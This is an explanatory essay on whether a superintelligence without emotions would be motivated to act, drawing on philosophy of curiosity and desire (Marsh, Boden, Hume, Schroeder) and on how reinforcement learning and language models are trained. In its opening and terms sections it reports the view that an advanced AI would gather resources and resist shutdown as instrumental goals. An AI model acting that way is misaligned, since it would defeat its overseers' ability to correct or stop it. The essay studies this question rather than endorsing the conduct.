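# Curiosity, emotion and the motives of a superintelligence

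## The argument that a mind without feelings would do nothing

The passivity argument holds that a mind without feelings would want nothing and therefore do nothing, however intelligent it was. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists debate it mostly in connection with superintelligence, meaning an artificial system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some of them expect such a system to gather resources and resist shutdown, because both would help with almost any task someone gave it. Defenders of the passivity argument reply that without curiosity or desires the system would not explore or seek anything, so its intelligence would go unused until a person gave it something to do. The dispute depends on older questions about what wanting is and whether it requires emotion.

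Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, gave the argument in its plainest form in 2015, when the website Edge asked nearly two hundred scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Her essay appears as *Caring Machines* in Brockman's collection of the answers, *What to Think About Machines That Think*. She starts with Elliot, a neurological patient who kept his intelligence after a brain injury but could no longer make simple choices. Marsh argues that to decide is to want one outcome more than another, and that wanting "is fundamentally emotional". People easily choose between an apple and an orange, for example, though no formula tells them which is better, so something other than calculation must settle the choice. Marsh thinks it is a felt pull toward one of the two, and that someone without that pull gets stuck.

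Marsh compares this to anhedonia, a loss of pleasure that occurs in severe depression. Some patients with anhedonia spend days in bed because, she argues, they expect nothing to feel good. A machine that could think but not feel would be in that state permanently. It could solve problems, which Marsh distinguishes from making decisions, but it would be indifferent to civil rights, government or anything else, and "rather than rising up it will remain forever bedbound". If engineers built a machine that could feel, however, Marsh would expect it to act, and she would want it to care about others as dolphins do and sharks do not. She doubts that this will happen soon, because neuroscientists are far from understanding how subjective experience arises in a brain.

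Margaret Boden, a British philosopher of AI who died in 2025, came to much the same view as Marsh, but she reasoned from needs rather than brains. Boden (2018), in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018*, argued that people care about things because they have needs, which are much the same in everyone. Goals vary, but a person accepts a goal only in relation to some need. Computers have no needs, so in her view they have no real goals either, and they cannot care. Her essay version for *Aeon*, *Robot says: Whatever*, opens with a Henry James character to whom nobody has ever really mattered. Boden wrote that this makes him unusual among humans but not among AI systems, because nothing matters to them.

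The blogger Taylor (2018), in *Three rules for any article on AI*, quotes much of the essay and argues with it. In the passages he quotes, Boden takes her list of needs from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, who in 1943 sorted them into five levels: biological needs, safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation. She then imagines a man queuing for a loaf of rye bread. He may be hungry, or he may want to paint the loaf, test it for ergot poisoning or use it in a religious ritual. She argues that what he is doing depends on many layers of purposes with needs at the bottom, and that a program has no such bottom layer. Its goals can always be explained by the goals of a human being. When the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it felt no satisfaction, whereas Garry Kasparov was devastated to lose at chess to a computer in 1997. Boden calls a computer's goals "empty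 of feeling", a phrase that The New York Times' *Margaret Boden, Philosopher of Artificial Intelligence, Dies at 88* (2025) also quotes from the essay.

Boden knew the computer scientist Steve Omohundro's opposing argument that an advanced AI would try to preserve itself for the sake of its goals. She thought he begged the question by assuming that a machine can have goals in the sense that involves caring. Taylor makes the same charge against Boden, saying that she assumes a machine cannot have such goals, and asks what is so special about silicon. He also distinguishes needing something from wanting it, which her argument treats as going together. Anything that keeps itself going needs energy and protection, whether or not it wants them.

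### The terms

Much of the disagreement comes from words that people use loosely in everyday speech. *Affect*, the broadest of them, covers every state that is good or bad for its subject or that pushes it to act, so a toothache, a gloomy mood and a craving for a cigarette all count. An *emotion* is a particular kind of affective episode. Fear, for example, combines an evaluation, bodily or attentional changes, a push to act and usually a feeling. When a child steps into the road in front of a car, the driver judges the situation dangerous, the driver's heart jumps and attention narrows, and the driver brakes and feels afraid. The *feeling* is only the conscious part of the emotion, what the fright is like for the driver.

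A *functional emotion* is an internal state that shapes behaviour as an emotion does, whether or not it is felt. The AI company Anthropic uses the phrase for its model Claude. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* quotes a description of Claude as having patterns of behaviour modelled on human emotions and driven by internal representations of emotion concepts. Anthropic adds that this does not mean the model experiences emotions as a human does.

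A *desire*, or want, is a state that disposes its subject to bring something about. Other things being equal, a woman who wants the window shut will get up and shut it. This definition leaves open whether a desire must also be felt, which is one of the points in dispute. People pursue a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it serves another goal. When someone walks to the shop for chocolate, the taste is the final goal and the walk is an instrumental one. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* repeats a joke by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Survival can therefore be an instrumental goal too, because it serves other goals.

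*Exploration* is behaviour that gathers information, whereas *curiosity* is a state that moves its subject to find something out for its own sake. A visitor who tries one side street after another in a strange town is exploring, whether she is curious about the town or just needs the station. *Expansion* means acquiring more matter, energy, computing power, territory or copies of oneself, as a bakery does when it opens a second shop. A *superintelligence* would be better than any human at nearly everything people do with their minds, from proving theorems to running a company, much as the best chess programs are at chess.

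### How machines come to pursue anything

In *reinforcement learning*, a program observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. The training procedure adjusts the program so that it more often picks actions that lead to a high total reward, usually a sum such as $r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$, where each $r$ is the reward at one step and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned by playing against itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The reward is used to calculate changes to the program's internal settings and is not something the program enjoys. After training, the program can go on playing well with no reward at all.

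A *language model* such as Claude starts instead as a large network that developers train to predict text. Given the words so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next fragment, and training raises the probability of the one that followed. The resulting model can continue almost any document, including both sides of an argument, but it has no settled role. Developers then train it to act as an assistant, using examples of good answers and reinforcement learning. The reward comes from human ratings, from another model that imitates those ratings, or from automatic checks such as whether code runs.

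Neither procedure requires anyone to install a feeling, yet both produce systems that steer toward particular results. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* points out that training selects settings for their performance on tasks, not for the survival of an individual system. The AI researcher Joscha Bach, in an excerpt that Bensinger (2015) includes in *What to think about machines that think*, calls intelligence a toolbox for reaching a given goal and says that it doesn't supply motives. He still expects machines to act, because he thinks they will take on, at least at first, the motives of the companies, governments and people who use them.

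### The argument step by step

With the terms fixed, the passivity argument goes like this:

1. A mind acts only if it wants something.
2. Wanting is an emotional state.
3. A machine has no emotions.
4. So a machine wants nothing, and it stays passive.

Anyone who accepts the three premises, and uses each word in the same sense throughout, has to accept the conclusion. The first premise goes back to David Hume's claim that reason alone never moves anyone to act.

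"Acts" has to mean more than "behaves" here, since AlphaGo chose moves and won. Marsh allows that machines solve problems, and Boden allowed that programs follow goals of a sort, but both deny that a machine would take up a cause of its own. "Passive" therefore has to mean something like "does nothing beyond what people set it to do", which is a much weaker claim than doing nothing at all. Harvey (2024) openly accepts the weaker version. He describes today's AI systems as tools with no motivations of their own, says that the robots "could not care less", and suggests that the blame for any danger may lie entirely with the humans who use them. A machine that is passive in this sense could still do a lot of damage on someone's orders.

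### What "wanting is an emotional state" can mean

The argument depends mostly on its premise about wanting, which can be read in at least three ways. It may mean that wanting requires a conscious feeling, a mechanism that works like an emotion, or a living body with needs. The claim that machines have no emotions means something different under each reading.

Ordinary experience suggests the version of the argument about conscious feelings. IAI's *To function in the real world, AI needs motivation* describes a mild hunger that a person notices and ignores, and one strong enough that the same person goes out into the cold to find food. Most people would say the difference is a feeling of inner pressure, and it is natural to suppose that this pressure makes the person act. In a 2014 review for The New York Review of Books, the philosopher John Searle argued that people who fear a malicious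 superintelligence must suppose that its malice is real, which it could not be without consciousness. *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* quotes him as saying that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". Searle relied on his Chinese room argument of 1980, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following rules for shuffling symbols. The man understands nothing, and Searle held that a computer does nothing more than he does. The mathematician Olle Häggström, writing on the blog of Oxford University Press, rejects the Chinese room argument and adds that even if it were sound, Searle's conclusion about robot uprisings would not follow.

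If wanting instead requires only a mechanism that marks some outcomes as better than others and keeps behaviour directed at them, then whether the mechanism comes with a feeling is a separate question. *Machine wanting* proposes such a mechanism, in which a small thing moves inside a larger field that directs it only loosely, so that it can stray and come back. The paper suggests that human wants work through some such arrangement in the brain. An ordinary computer might be able to simulate the arrangement, although the paper also gives reasons to think that new hardware would do better. IAI's *A puzzle about emotional robots* describes the resulting tension between reasons to think that any autonomous agent must have something like emotion and reasons to think that no robot could.

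On the machinery version, "a machine has no emotions" is a claim about how engineers have built particular machines, so it could be true of some and false of others. The neuroscientist Kate Jeffery, another contributor to the 2015 collection, expects that machines living among people will need happiness, rage and jealousy to respond properly, but she sets aside whether they would feel them. Vaidya (2025) argues in *Can Machines Have Emotions* that anger requires a certain judgement but no characteristic feeling or bodily profile. A machine with general intelligence could make that judgement, so it could be angry.

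Boden's claim about needs belongs with the living-body version. In the passages that Taylor quotes, she says that needs are intrinsic to "autonomously existing systems", by which she means organisms, and that it makes no sense to ascribe them to artefacts. Jaeger (2023), a biologist, argues that living things can set their own goals because they manufacture themselves, whereas an algorithm gets its target from outside. Arikha (2015), in *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, likewise ties human thinking to emotions that live in a body, and she does not believe that anyone can replicate an embodied emotional being. On these accounts, even a very clever circuit would fall short because it would have nothing at stake. The psychiatrist David Silbersweig, whose comment on Boden appears in the Michael Dukakis Institute's *Robots won't take over the world because of their lack of emotions*,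 is less sure that biology sets a permanent limit. He thinks that complex non-human systems might develop a meaningful kind of subjectivity, though he concedes that verifying it would be a problem.

The three versions apply very differently to a robot vacuum cleaner. When its battery runs low, an internal signal interrupts the cleaning and sends it back to its charger. Few people think the robot feels anything, so on the conscious version it wants nothing. On the machinery version it has at least something crudely like a want. On the living-body version it depends on electricity but does not build or repair itself, and Boden would have said that it is the owner who needs the battery charged.

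The argument works only if "emotion" means the same thing throughout. If someone uses evidence about brain circuits to show that wanting is emotional, but then says machines lack emotions because they are not conscious, the conclusion does not follow. Marsh comes close to this. She traces wanting to activity in particular circuits, including the amygdala and the nucleus accumbens, which respond to signs that something good or bad may be coming. But she says that machines lack the *experience* of wanting. Her conclusion follows only if those circuits cannot function without the experience, or if a machine cannot have anything that serves the same function.

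## Whether curiosity is an emotion, a desire or something simpler

Curiosity matters to the passivity argument because it usually explains why people investigate things that bring no food, money or safety. If curiosity is an emotion, a machine without emotions has no curiosity, and a defender of the argument would expect it not to explore the world. But philosophers and psychologists disagree about what curiosity is, and their accounts have different implications for a mind that feels nothing.

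Three examples help distinguish the accounts. A raccoon works at the latch of a sealed bin. A detective keeps investigating a case he finds dull because a client is paying him. A woman lies awake because nobody at the pub quiz could tell her which album has sold the most copies, although nothing in her life depends on the answer.

### Curiosity as an emotion

The philosopher Michael Brady calls curiosity an emotion. In *Curiosity and Pleasure* (2018) he points out that it has most of the parts that psychologists look for in an emotion. It shows on the face, so parents can tell whether a small child is interested, surprised or bored even when only the child can see the object. It fixes attention, and it feels like being caught up and wanting to go further. It also involves an *appraisal*, a quick evaluation of the situation, as fear involves an appraisal of danger. Brady takes the details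 of this appraisal from the psychologist Paul Silvia, who thinks people become curious when they judge that something is new or puzzling and that they could come to understand it.

Several experiments support Silvia's view. When people ranked randomly generated polygons, they found the complex ones the most interesting and the simplest ones the most enjoyable. Readers were interested in stories that created uncertainty and then resolved it, whether the ending was happy or sad, but they enjoyed the ones with happy endings. Art experts, who expect to understand difficult pictures, find them more interesting than novices do.

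These results slightly weaken Marsh's comparison of an unfeeling machine with depressed patients who stay in bed because they expect nothing to feel good. Interest and enjoyment follow different patterns, so a person can pursue something without expecting to enjoy it much. But the people in the experiments presumably still felt interested, so the results don't show whether anything could be interested without feeling.

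On Brady's account, an emotion is a cluster of parts, some of which can be missing, so classing curiosity as an emotion doesn't by itself rule out curiosity in a machine without feelings. A man with a paralysed face can be curious. A machine with no face, pulse or feelings could check whether an input was new and whether it was likely to understand it, and then give the input more attention. That would be a functional emotion. Whether it would also be curiosity depends on whether feeling is an essential part of the cluster, which experiments on people who have all the parts can't settle.

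### Why people ignore most gaps in their knowledge

The sleepless woman best fits a theory from the economist George Loewenstein. *The psychology of curiosity* (Loewenstein, 1994) describes curiosity as a "cognitively induced deprivation" that arises when someone perceives a gap in what they know or understand. Loewenstein wanted to explain why curiosity is so intense and impulsive but passes so quickly, and why the answer so often disappoints. The woman may get up at two in the morning to look up the album and hardly care about it by breakfast.

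Loewenstein's gap lies between what people know and what they *wish* to know, so a being that wished to know nothing would have no such gap, however ignorant it was. Registering an empty database entry is therefore not enough to give a program this kind of curiosity. The theory explains curiosity partly in terms of wanting, but it cannot show by itself whether wanting needs a feeling. An unfeeling machine could be curious if "deprivation" means a lack that the system registers and works to remove, as a robot vacuum cleaner does with a low battery, but not if it means an unpleasant experience.

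*An Integrative Appraisal Model of Epistemic Curiosity* (Erdemli, Audrin and Sander, 2025) cites some brain evidence for the view that curiosity is unpleasant. Jepma and colleagues (2012) made people curious with blurry pictures and found activity in regions associated with conflict and arousal. Relieving the curiosity activated regions associated with reward. But Erdemli and her co-authors think the gap theory leaves something out. Everyone is ignorant of nearly everything, and if noticing a gap in their knowledge were enough to make people want to fill it, "encyclopedias would be addictive".

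Their own model puts an appraisal between the gap and the curiosity. Applied to the album question, it goes like this:

1. The woman notices that she does not know the answer.
2. She evaluates the gap automatically. The evaluation covers its relevance (whether it is new, pleasant or connected with her goals), its likely consequences, her *coping potential* (whether she could handle the answer and adjust to it) and how it fits with her own and other people's standards.
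3. If relevance and coping potential are both high, she becomes curious. Her body becomes more aroused, her pupils may widen, and she feels curious. The answer now has the value of a reward, and she wants it.
4. She looks for the answer if the situation allows. At a funeral she would probably leave her phone in her pocket.
5. She finds out, and she likes the answer more or less than she expected to.
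6. The difference changes how much she will expect to enjoy learning about records next time.

Researchers usually measure the difference between how curious people were before getting an answer and how satisfied they are with it. Repeated pleasant surprises about a subject can build a lasting interest in it. Someone who can't get an answer may become frustrated or turn to other rewards such as food.

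The model also explains why people avoid some important information. Someone who suspects their spouse of having an affair may want to know the truth if they think they could repair the marriage or leave it, but may be afraid to know if they can't afford a divorce. Relevance is high in both situations, but low coping potential produces anxiety instead of curiosity. The appraisal of relevance also helps to explain the finding that people become more curious about an answer if they have to guess it first, because they then also want to know whether they were right.

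Erdemli and colleagues say their model would be refuted if people were curious about a gap in their knowledge that they appraised as low in both relevance and coping potential. The album question has no use, but it could still score highly on relevance, which in their model also includes novelty and pleasantness. This broad definition helps the model explain the sleepless woman's case, but it also makes the model harder to refute unless researchers measure the appraisals separately from the curiosity they are supposed to explain.

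Erdemli and colleagues describe curiosity as both an emotion and a way of anticipating a reward. Both descriptions come from creatures with bodies and feelings, but much of the sequence in their model consists of evaluating, comparing and updating, which programs can do. The researchers suggest that computational accounts of curiosity, some of which already improve the performance of artificial agents, could help turn the model into a program. Such a program would carry out most of the steps whether or not it consciously felt curious.

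### The desire to know

Many philosophers have taken curiosity to be a desire to know something. Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends this view but rejects the simple version. Someone may want to know whether the pharmacy is open because they need medicine, or how many stairs a building has because their boss told them to find out, without being curious. Haziza therefore counts a desire to know as curiosity only if the person wants the knowledge for its own sake. It must also be a desire to *come* to know, since people may want to keep knowledge they already have without being curious about it.

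The desire also need not override a person's other desires. Haziza considers a box whose contents will kill anyone who learns what they are. A person might be very curious about the box and still refuse to look, just as someone on a diet may want chocolate and not eat it.

Haziza grants that curiosity has much in common with emotions, because it moves people and they can feel it more or less strongly. He still classes it as a desire because it can be satisfied or frustrated, which he thinks is not true of anger or resentment. That contrast isn't very sharp, since an apology seems to satisfy some anger. His evidence from language is better. "I'm curious to meet the new neighbour" makes sense, but "I'm curious to go to sleep" is odd unless the speaker hopes to learn something by it, such as what they will dream next. Being curious to do something seems to mean wanting to do it in order to find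 something out.

If Haziza is right, a being without emotions could be curious as long as it could desire knowledge for its own sake without feeling anything. His definition doesn't require the desire to be felt.

Philosophers also disagree about what satisfies curiosity. Haziza avoids saying that a curious person wants to know "the answer" to a question. Suppose Ann is curious where she can buy an Italian newspaper. Many shops sell one, and the names of a few will be enough for her, so there is no single answer that she wants. Someone who asks who came to a party, by contrast, may want to know about every guest. Haziza instead says that Ann wants to know where she can buy the paper.

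He then argues that only knowledge will satisfy her. Someone may believe, correctly and with good reason, that their lottery ticket lost and still be curious whether it won. Knowing, however, seems to rule out curiosity, since "I know who won the game, but I'm curious who won the game" sounds like a contradiction. Dennis Whitcomb, whose *Curiosity was framed* (2010) helped start the current debate, also holds that only knowledge satisfies curiosity.

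Morton's *Epistemic emotions* gives a slightly different account, in which curiosity lasts until we "take ourselves to know". Someone who has tossed a coin seven times and got four tails may be sure enough of its fairness to place a small bet, but will stay curious about it. People can also take themselves to know things that are false. If a confident friend gives the sleepless woman the wrong album, she will stop wondering and fall asleep. Haziza could reply that her curiosity has ended without being satisfied, just as a man who wants a diamond may stop looking once he has bought a convincing fake. That seems right about the meaning of "satisfied", but Morton's version is more useful for predicting what someone will do, because people stop looking when they think they know.

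A further difficulty is that some curiosity doesn't seem to be about a question. *Two Kinds of Curiosity* (Dover, 2023) describes curiosity directed at an object that matters to the inquirer emotionally as well as intellectually, and compares it to love in Plato's *Symposium*. A person fascinated with someone in this way may have no particular question whose answer would end the fascination. Haziza thinks that curiosity about a thing always comes down to curiosity about some question concerning it, but he doesn't discuss it further. If Dover is right, at least one kind of curiosity has an emotional side that an unfeeling machine could not share.

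### Carruthers and the raccoon

A raccoon trying to open a sealed bin may just be hungry. UBC's *Raccoons solve puzzles for the fun of it, new study finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hannah Griebling and Sarah Benson-Amram tried to separate hunger from curiosity. They gave captive raccoons a box with nine entrances, which had latches, sliding doors or knobs at three levels of difficulty. Each 20-minute trial began with one marshmallow in the box. Raccoons often ate it and then kept opening other entrances. They tried many entrances in varying order when these were easy, and relied more on one that worked when they were hard, though they still tried others. The raccoons may have been hoping for a second marshmallow, but no trial offered one, so that hope should have faded.

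On the desire-to-know account, a curious raccoon must want to know something, perhaps how the latch opens. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, thinks this requires too much of animals. In *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* he notes that researchers still dispute whether even monkeys can represent their own states of mind, and a desire to know seems to require representing knowledge. Yet monkeys and pigeons will give something up to learn whether a reward is coming, though they can't affect it. He compares curiosity to hunger. Hunger functions to get nutrients into the body, but a hungry animal doesn't need any idea of nutrients and only has to be drawn to the food in front of it.

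Carruthers used to hold that a curious animal has a question in mind, such as "what is around here?", without having any thought about knowledge. He has since dropped this view, partly because curiosity fades gradually. A young rat in a new maze runs up and down the corridors until it knows them well. If it were only asking "what is around here?", learning about the first corner would already have given it an answer. He could make the question more detailed to fit the behaviour, but it would then be implausibly complicated for a rat.

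Carruthers's new theory leaves out the question. When an animal comes across something relevant to its life, its brain begins to recognise it or predict what will happen next. Carruthers gives the example of a chimpanzee who hears the leader of her group threaten an adolescent male. If she expects the leader to win, she loses interest. If she hears the second-ranking male threaten the leader, neither outcome seems likely enough, and a signal that amounts to "unknown" wins out over both predictions in her brain. That signal directly sets off tendencies to look, approach, sniff or handle, depending on the species. The brain also forecasts the results of these actions and gives each forecast a *valence* (a positive or negative value), so an animal can weigh its interest in a bear against its fear of one. Learning is rewarding, and as it weakens the "unknown" signal, the urge to investigate fades.

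The raccoon fits this theory well. It is drawn to an unopened latch, finds opening it rewarding, and is less drawn to a familiar one. But Haziza has a good reply in defense of the view that animals can want to know. People readily say that a cat wants to look out of the window, although looking is also a state of the cat's mind. If an animal can detect that it lacks some knowledge and reliably acts to get it, he sees no reason to deny that it wants to know, whatever concepts it has. Carruthers accepts that the animal detects its ignorance, so the two disagree mainly about how much an animal must represent to count as wanting knowledge.

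Carruthers's theory of curiosity requires less intellect than Haziza's, but it still treats curiosity as affective, so a being that attached no value to anything would not be curious. However, he describes valence as a representation of how valuable something is in the circumstances, on a common scale that lets the brain compare options. Animals may feel valence, but a machine could represent and compare values in the same way without feeling anything.

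### The bored detective

A detective may work hard to find an answer because the client is paying, without being curious about it. Morton calls people in this position professional knowers, and includes scientists, scholars and fortune-tellers along with detectives. They often look for the truth because it is their job, and the answer may matter only to someone else. Ross (2018), in *The Virtue of Curiosity*, gives the example of a worker who wants to know how many reams of paper are in the cupboard because the boss asked. Ross also describes a student who works through logic exercises because he thinks they will do him good, but only finds them frustrating.

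All these people are exploring, since they are gathering information, but curiosity isn't what moves them. In *The interrogative structure of inquiry*, the philosopher Jane Friedman stresses that inquiry is something people do and not only a state of mind. Her theory also ties inquiring to having an attitude toward a question. As Pautz (2015) describes the theory in *Comments on Jane Friedman, "Inquiry and Belief"*, the attitude can be curiosity, wondering, deliberating or investigating, and any one of them is enough. The detective is investigating, so he counts as an inquirer even if he is bored throughout.

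The detective's need to answer the main question is enough reason for him to go to the next witness, though he will often be curious too. Morton observes that most people become curious about some of the questions that come up in a practical inquiry, and Ross argues that a practical goal can produce real curiosity, as when a James Bond villain wakes up desperate to learn whether Bond has walked into his trap. But Morton adds that nobody becomes curious about all of these questions, and that most inquiry can go on without curiosity.

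A curious detective might still spend a weekend on a strange detail the client doesn't care about, while the bored one would stop when the client stopped paying. Morton thinks a complete lack of curiosity would rule out some of the most creative inquiry, which is relevant to whether science could do without curiosity. He thinks the lack would make inquiry harder but not impossible for most everyday purposes.

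He also suggests that other emotions help people inquire well. Someone testing whether the plastic in babies' bottles causes cancer has to decide which of many remote possibilities to check, and worry about having missed something can guide that choice. A bored detective may need some of this worry too. But the choice depends on how likely each possibility is and how bad it would be to miss it. Worry keeps a person's attention on these considerations, and an inquirer that could estimate them another way might not need it.

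### If curiosity is affective by definition

Carruthers says there is no doubt that curiosity is an affective state, and Erdemli and colleagues define it as one. If they are right, a machine with no affect could never be curious, whatever it did. But the passivity argument is about what the machine would do, and the example of the detective shows that someone can explore without curiosity, so a machine with no affect could still explore.

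The definition has another drawback for a defender of the argument. Carruthers counts desires as affective, along with moods, emotions, pleasure and pain. If affect is defined this broadly, saying that a machine has no affect already assumes that it has no desires, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Limiting affect to conscious feelings avoids that problem, but then it is no longer obvious that all curiosity is affective. Even Erdemli and colleagues, who include a conscious feeling in their model, allow that some of the wanting in curiosity may be unconscious, and the evidence about dopamine discussed later makes that more plausible.

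But the bored detective does not refute the whole passivity argument. He explores because he wants his fee, and Marsh would call this want an emotion even if the detective's interest in the case is not one. A machine could be like him only if it could want something, or have something that functioned like a want, without feeling anything.

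## Whether wanting something requires feeling something

Whether a machine could be like the bored detective depends on what it takes to want a fee. Philosophers usually start with David Hume, who argued that reason alone can't move anyone to act without a passion. At first sight this supports the passivity argument, because machines don't seem to have passions.

### Hume's argument

Hume published *A Treatise of Human Nature* in 1739 and 1740, when he was still in his twenties. Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of that book, argues as follows:

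1. Reason does two things. It works out relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, and it discovers facts about the world, above all what causes what.
2. Relations between ideas move nobody by themselves. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and the total only tells him how much to pay.
3. Knowledge of causes and effects moves nobody by itself either. If someone is indifferent to both the cause and the effect, the connection between them doesn't matter to that person.
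4. What makes people care is a passion, an attraction or aversion that usually comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. It spreads from a thing to its causes and effects, and reason finds out what these are.
5. So reason directs action but never produces it alone.

A woman who dreads toothache will want to see a dentist once she learns that dentists can prevent it. If she didn't mind toothache and cared about nothing else a dentist could do for her, learning this wouldn't make her want to go.

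Hume infers that reason can't resist a passion either, because only a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason produces none. This is why he says that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". He adds that a passion represents nothing, so it can't be false. We can call it unreasonable only when it rests on a mistaken belief or when the person acting on it chooses means that won't work. On this view, someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a scratched finger has made no error of reasoning. The claim that passions represent nothing is doubtful, since a fear of dogs is surely about dogs, but the five steps don't depend on it.

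Commentators disagree about what Hume meant by the prospect of pleasure. Radcliffe, in *Hume on the Nature of Morality*, reports that some think it is a belief about the future, which would mean that certain beliefs can move people after all. She thinks the motivation comes from pleasure the person has already felt. Someone who has enjoyed a cool drink on a hot day desires drinks like that one, and reasoning directs that desire to a new drink of the same kind. If she is right, a machine that had never felt pleasure couldn't acquire desires this way. But Hume also believed in instincts, such as benevolence and kindness to children, that move people without earlier pleasure.

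Hume also knew that people often act without feeling much. He attributed this to *calm passions*, which are "more known by their effects than by the immediate feeling or sensation". A man who pays into his pension every month for thirty years may never feel anything about old age, but his regular payments show that he cares about it. Hume thought that people mistake calm passions for reason because neither is strongly felt. In his view, what they call strength of mind is calm passions prevailing over violent ones.

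Hume supports the passivity argument less than he seems to, because he allowed for calm passions. In *Of liberty and necessity*, he lists desire and aversion among the passions, along with grief, joy, hope and fear, so an action that needs a passion doesn't necessarily need a strong emotion. But he didn't say that calm passions are completely unfelt, and he classed passions as impressions, which are a kind of experience. Later philosophers had to decide whether something could have the effects of a desire without any experience, and whether it would still be a desire.

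### Needing a desire and having a feeling

Someone can accept that action requires a desire without accepting Marsh's view that a desire is a feeling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Ben, who wants new skates for two or three months before he gets them. For most of that time he isn't thinking about skates or feeling anything about them, yet it seems true that he wants them. People who think desire depends on feeling have to say that Ben is disposed to feel something when skates come to mind.

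Many modern followers of Hume define their position by its claim about action. Sinhababu holds that the only states of mind an action requires are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. He adds that reasoning can change someone's desires only if it starts from a desire. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, observes that this kind of account identifies a desire by its role alongside belief, not by how it feels.

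The Conscious Entities blog post *Getting Emotional* applies much the same idea to machines. It agrees with Hume that pure reason gives nobody a reason to do anything, but argues that a wish to survive and a few simple drives would soon generate many further motives, with no need for emotions. One reader asked in reply what a drive is, if not an emotion. Answering that requires a theory of desire.

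### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers who have a theory of desire think that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. On this view, Nora wants tea if she is disposed to put the kettle on, go to the shop or ask a friend, depending on what she thinks would work, though she may do none of these if she wants something else more. Michael Smith, one of the best-known defenders of this view, distinguishes desires from beliefs by their *direction of fit* in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). If there is no tea in the cupboard, Nora should give up any belief that there is, but if she wants tea there, she should put some there.

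An unfeeling machine could have desires of this kind, provided it had beliefs and reliably did what it believed would bring about some result. But the theory may be too broad. Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player who believes a certain serve will produce a double fault may end up serving that way without wanting to double-fault. Some philosophers answer that a desire must have the function of producing its result, which the player's belief doesn't have. The theory may also be too narrow, because people seem to want things that no action could achieve, such as never to have been born.

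Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare raise a different worry about Smith's version. If anything that gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition, and Hume's thesis becomes trivial. The same worry applies to the passivity argument. If its defenders use the word "want" more broadly, they can more safely claim that a mind acts only if it wants something, but it becomes harder to believe that all wanting is emotional.

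### Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure

Galen Strawson ties desire to pleasure in *Mental Reality* (1994). In the version that Smithies draws from the book in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased on believing that it has happened, or displeased on believing that it hasn't. Smithies thinks this is nearly right but fails for fragile desires. In his example, Charlotte wants to see an obscure sport again but loses interest once she is certain whether she will get the chance. She does enjoy *imagining* the game, so Smithies says that to want something is to be disposed to take pleasure in imagining it, or displeasure in imagining its absence.

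This theory explains how people know what they want. Someone wondering whether to have another glass of wine can imagine drinking it and notice whether the thought is pleasant. Smithies also argues that desires give people reasons to act, whereas a mere push toward acting does not. He borrows Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he sees. The man doesn't want music or news and takes no pleasure in the thought of a radio being on. He just turns it on unless there is some danger, such as a bomb wired to the switch. Quinn thinks the man has no reason to turn on the radios, and Smithies concludes that the man doesn't want to turn them on.

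Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, objects that people want many things they find unpleasant. Jock wants to go jogging before breakfast and take cold showers because he thinks they will make him healthy, but he may hate every minute. Smithies answers cases like this by saying that a man who must walk a long way in the sun to buy beer may take pleasure in the thought of walking *in order to get beer*, though not in the walk itself. That works for the beer, but it seems forced for Roughley's example of a cleaner who empties an office bin because it is her job. She can truthfully say that she wants to empty the bin without looking forward to it. Explaining desire in terms of pleasure may also be circular because, as The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* notes, most philosophers explain pleasure as an experience that people want to have or continue.

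If Smithies is right, an unfeeling machine has no desires, but it could still act. By Smithies's account, the man with the radios turns them on without any desire to do so. Strawson imagined beings called Aldebaranians who have no affect and therefore, he thinks, no desires. They still have states that interact with their information and cause them "to move in apparently goal-directed ways" (quoted in Smithies, *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status*).

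The pleasure theory supports the claim that wanting requires feeling, but it undermines the claim that a mind acts only if it wants something. The action theory supports the second claim but undermines the first. The passivity argument works only if both claims are true of the same kind of wanting, and neither theory supports both.

### Desire as a reward signal

Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) sets out three main views of what is essential to desire: action, pleasure and a kind of learning. He favors learning. He thinks that a single brain system, which releases dopamine, causes the actions and pleasures that usually go with wanting, but that the system's own output is a signal for unconscious learning. When Nora gets the tea she wants, the signal changes how she will tend to think and act later. On this theory, to want tea is to use representations of having tea as a reward in this kind of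 learning, and pleasure is only one of the usual effects. Carolyn Morillo looked at the same brain system and concluded that its activity *is* pleasure, so the choice between the two views depends partly on evidence about the brain.

The theory allows a creature that can neither move nor feel to have desires, as long as it can represent things and learn in the right way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that this sounds outlandish. Such a creature could want sunny days without feeling glad when the sun comes out or doing anything to bring it about. The theory also implies that an unfeeling machine could want things, and a reinforcement learning program is an obvious candidate. AlphaZero might count as wanting to win during training, if it represents winning and doesn't just receive a numerical reward.

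AlphaZero is harder to classify after training, because it keeps playing without any reward. On a strict reading of Schroeder's theory, it stopped wanting to win when its training ended and, like the man with the radios, now produces a result it doesn't desire. One could avoid this conclusion by saying that a capacity to learn still counts as desire after somebody has switched it off.

### The Weather Watchers

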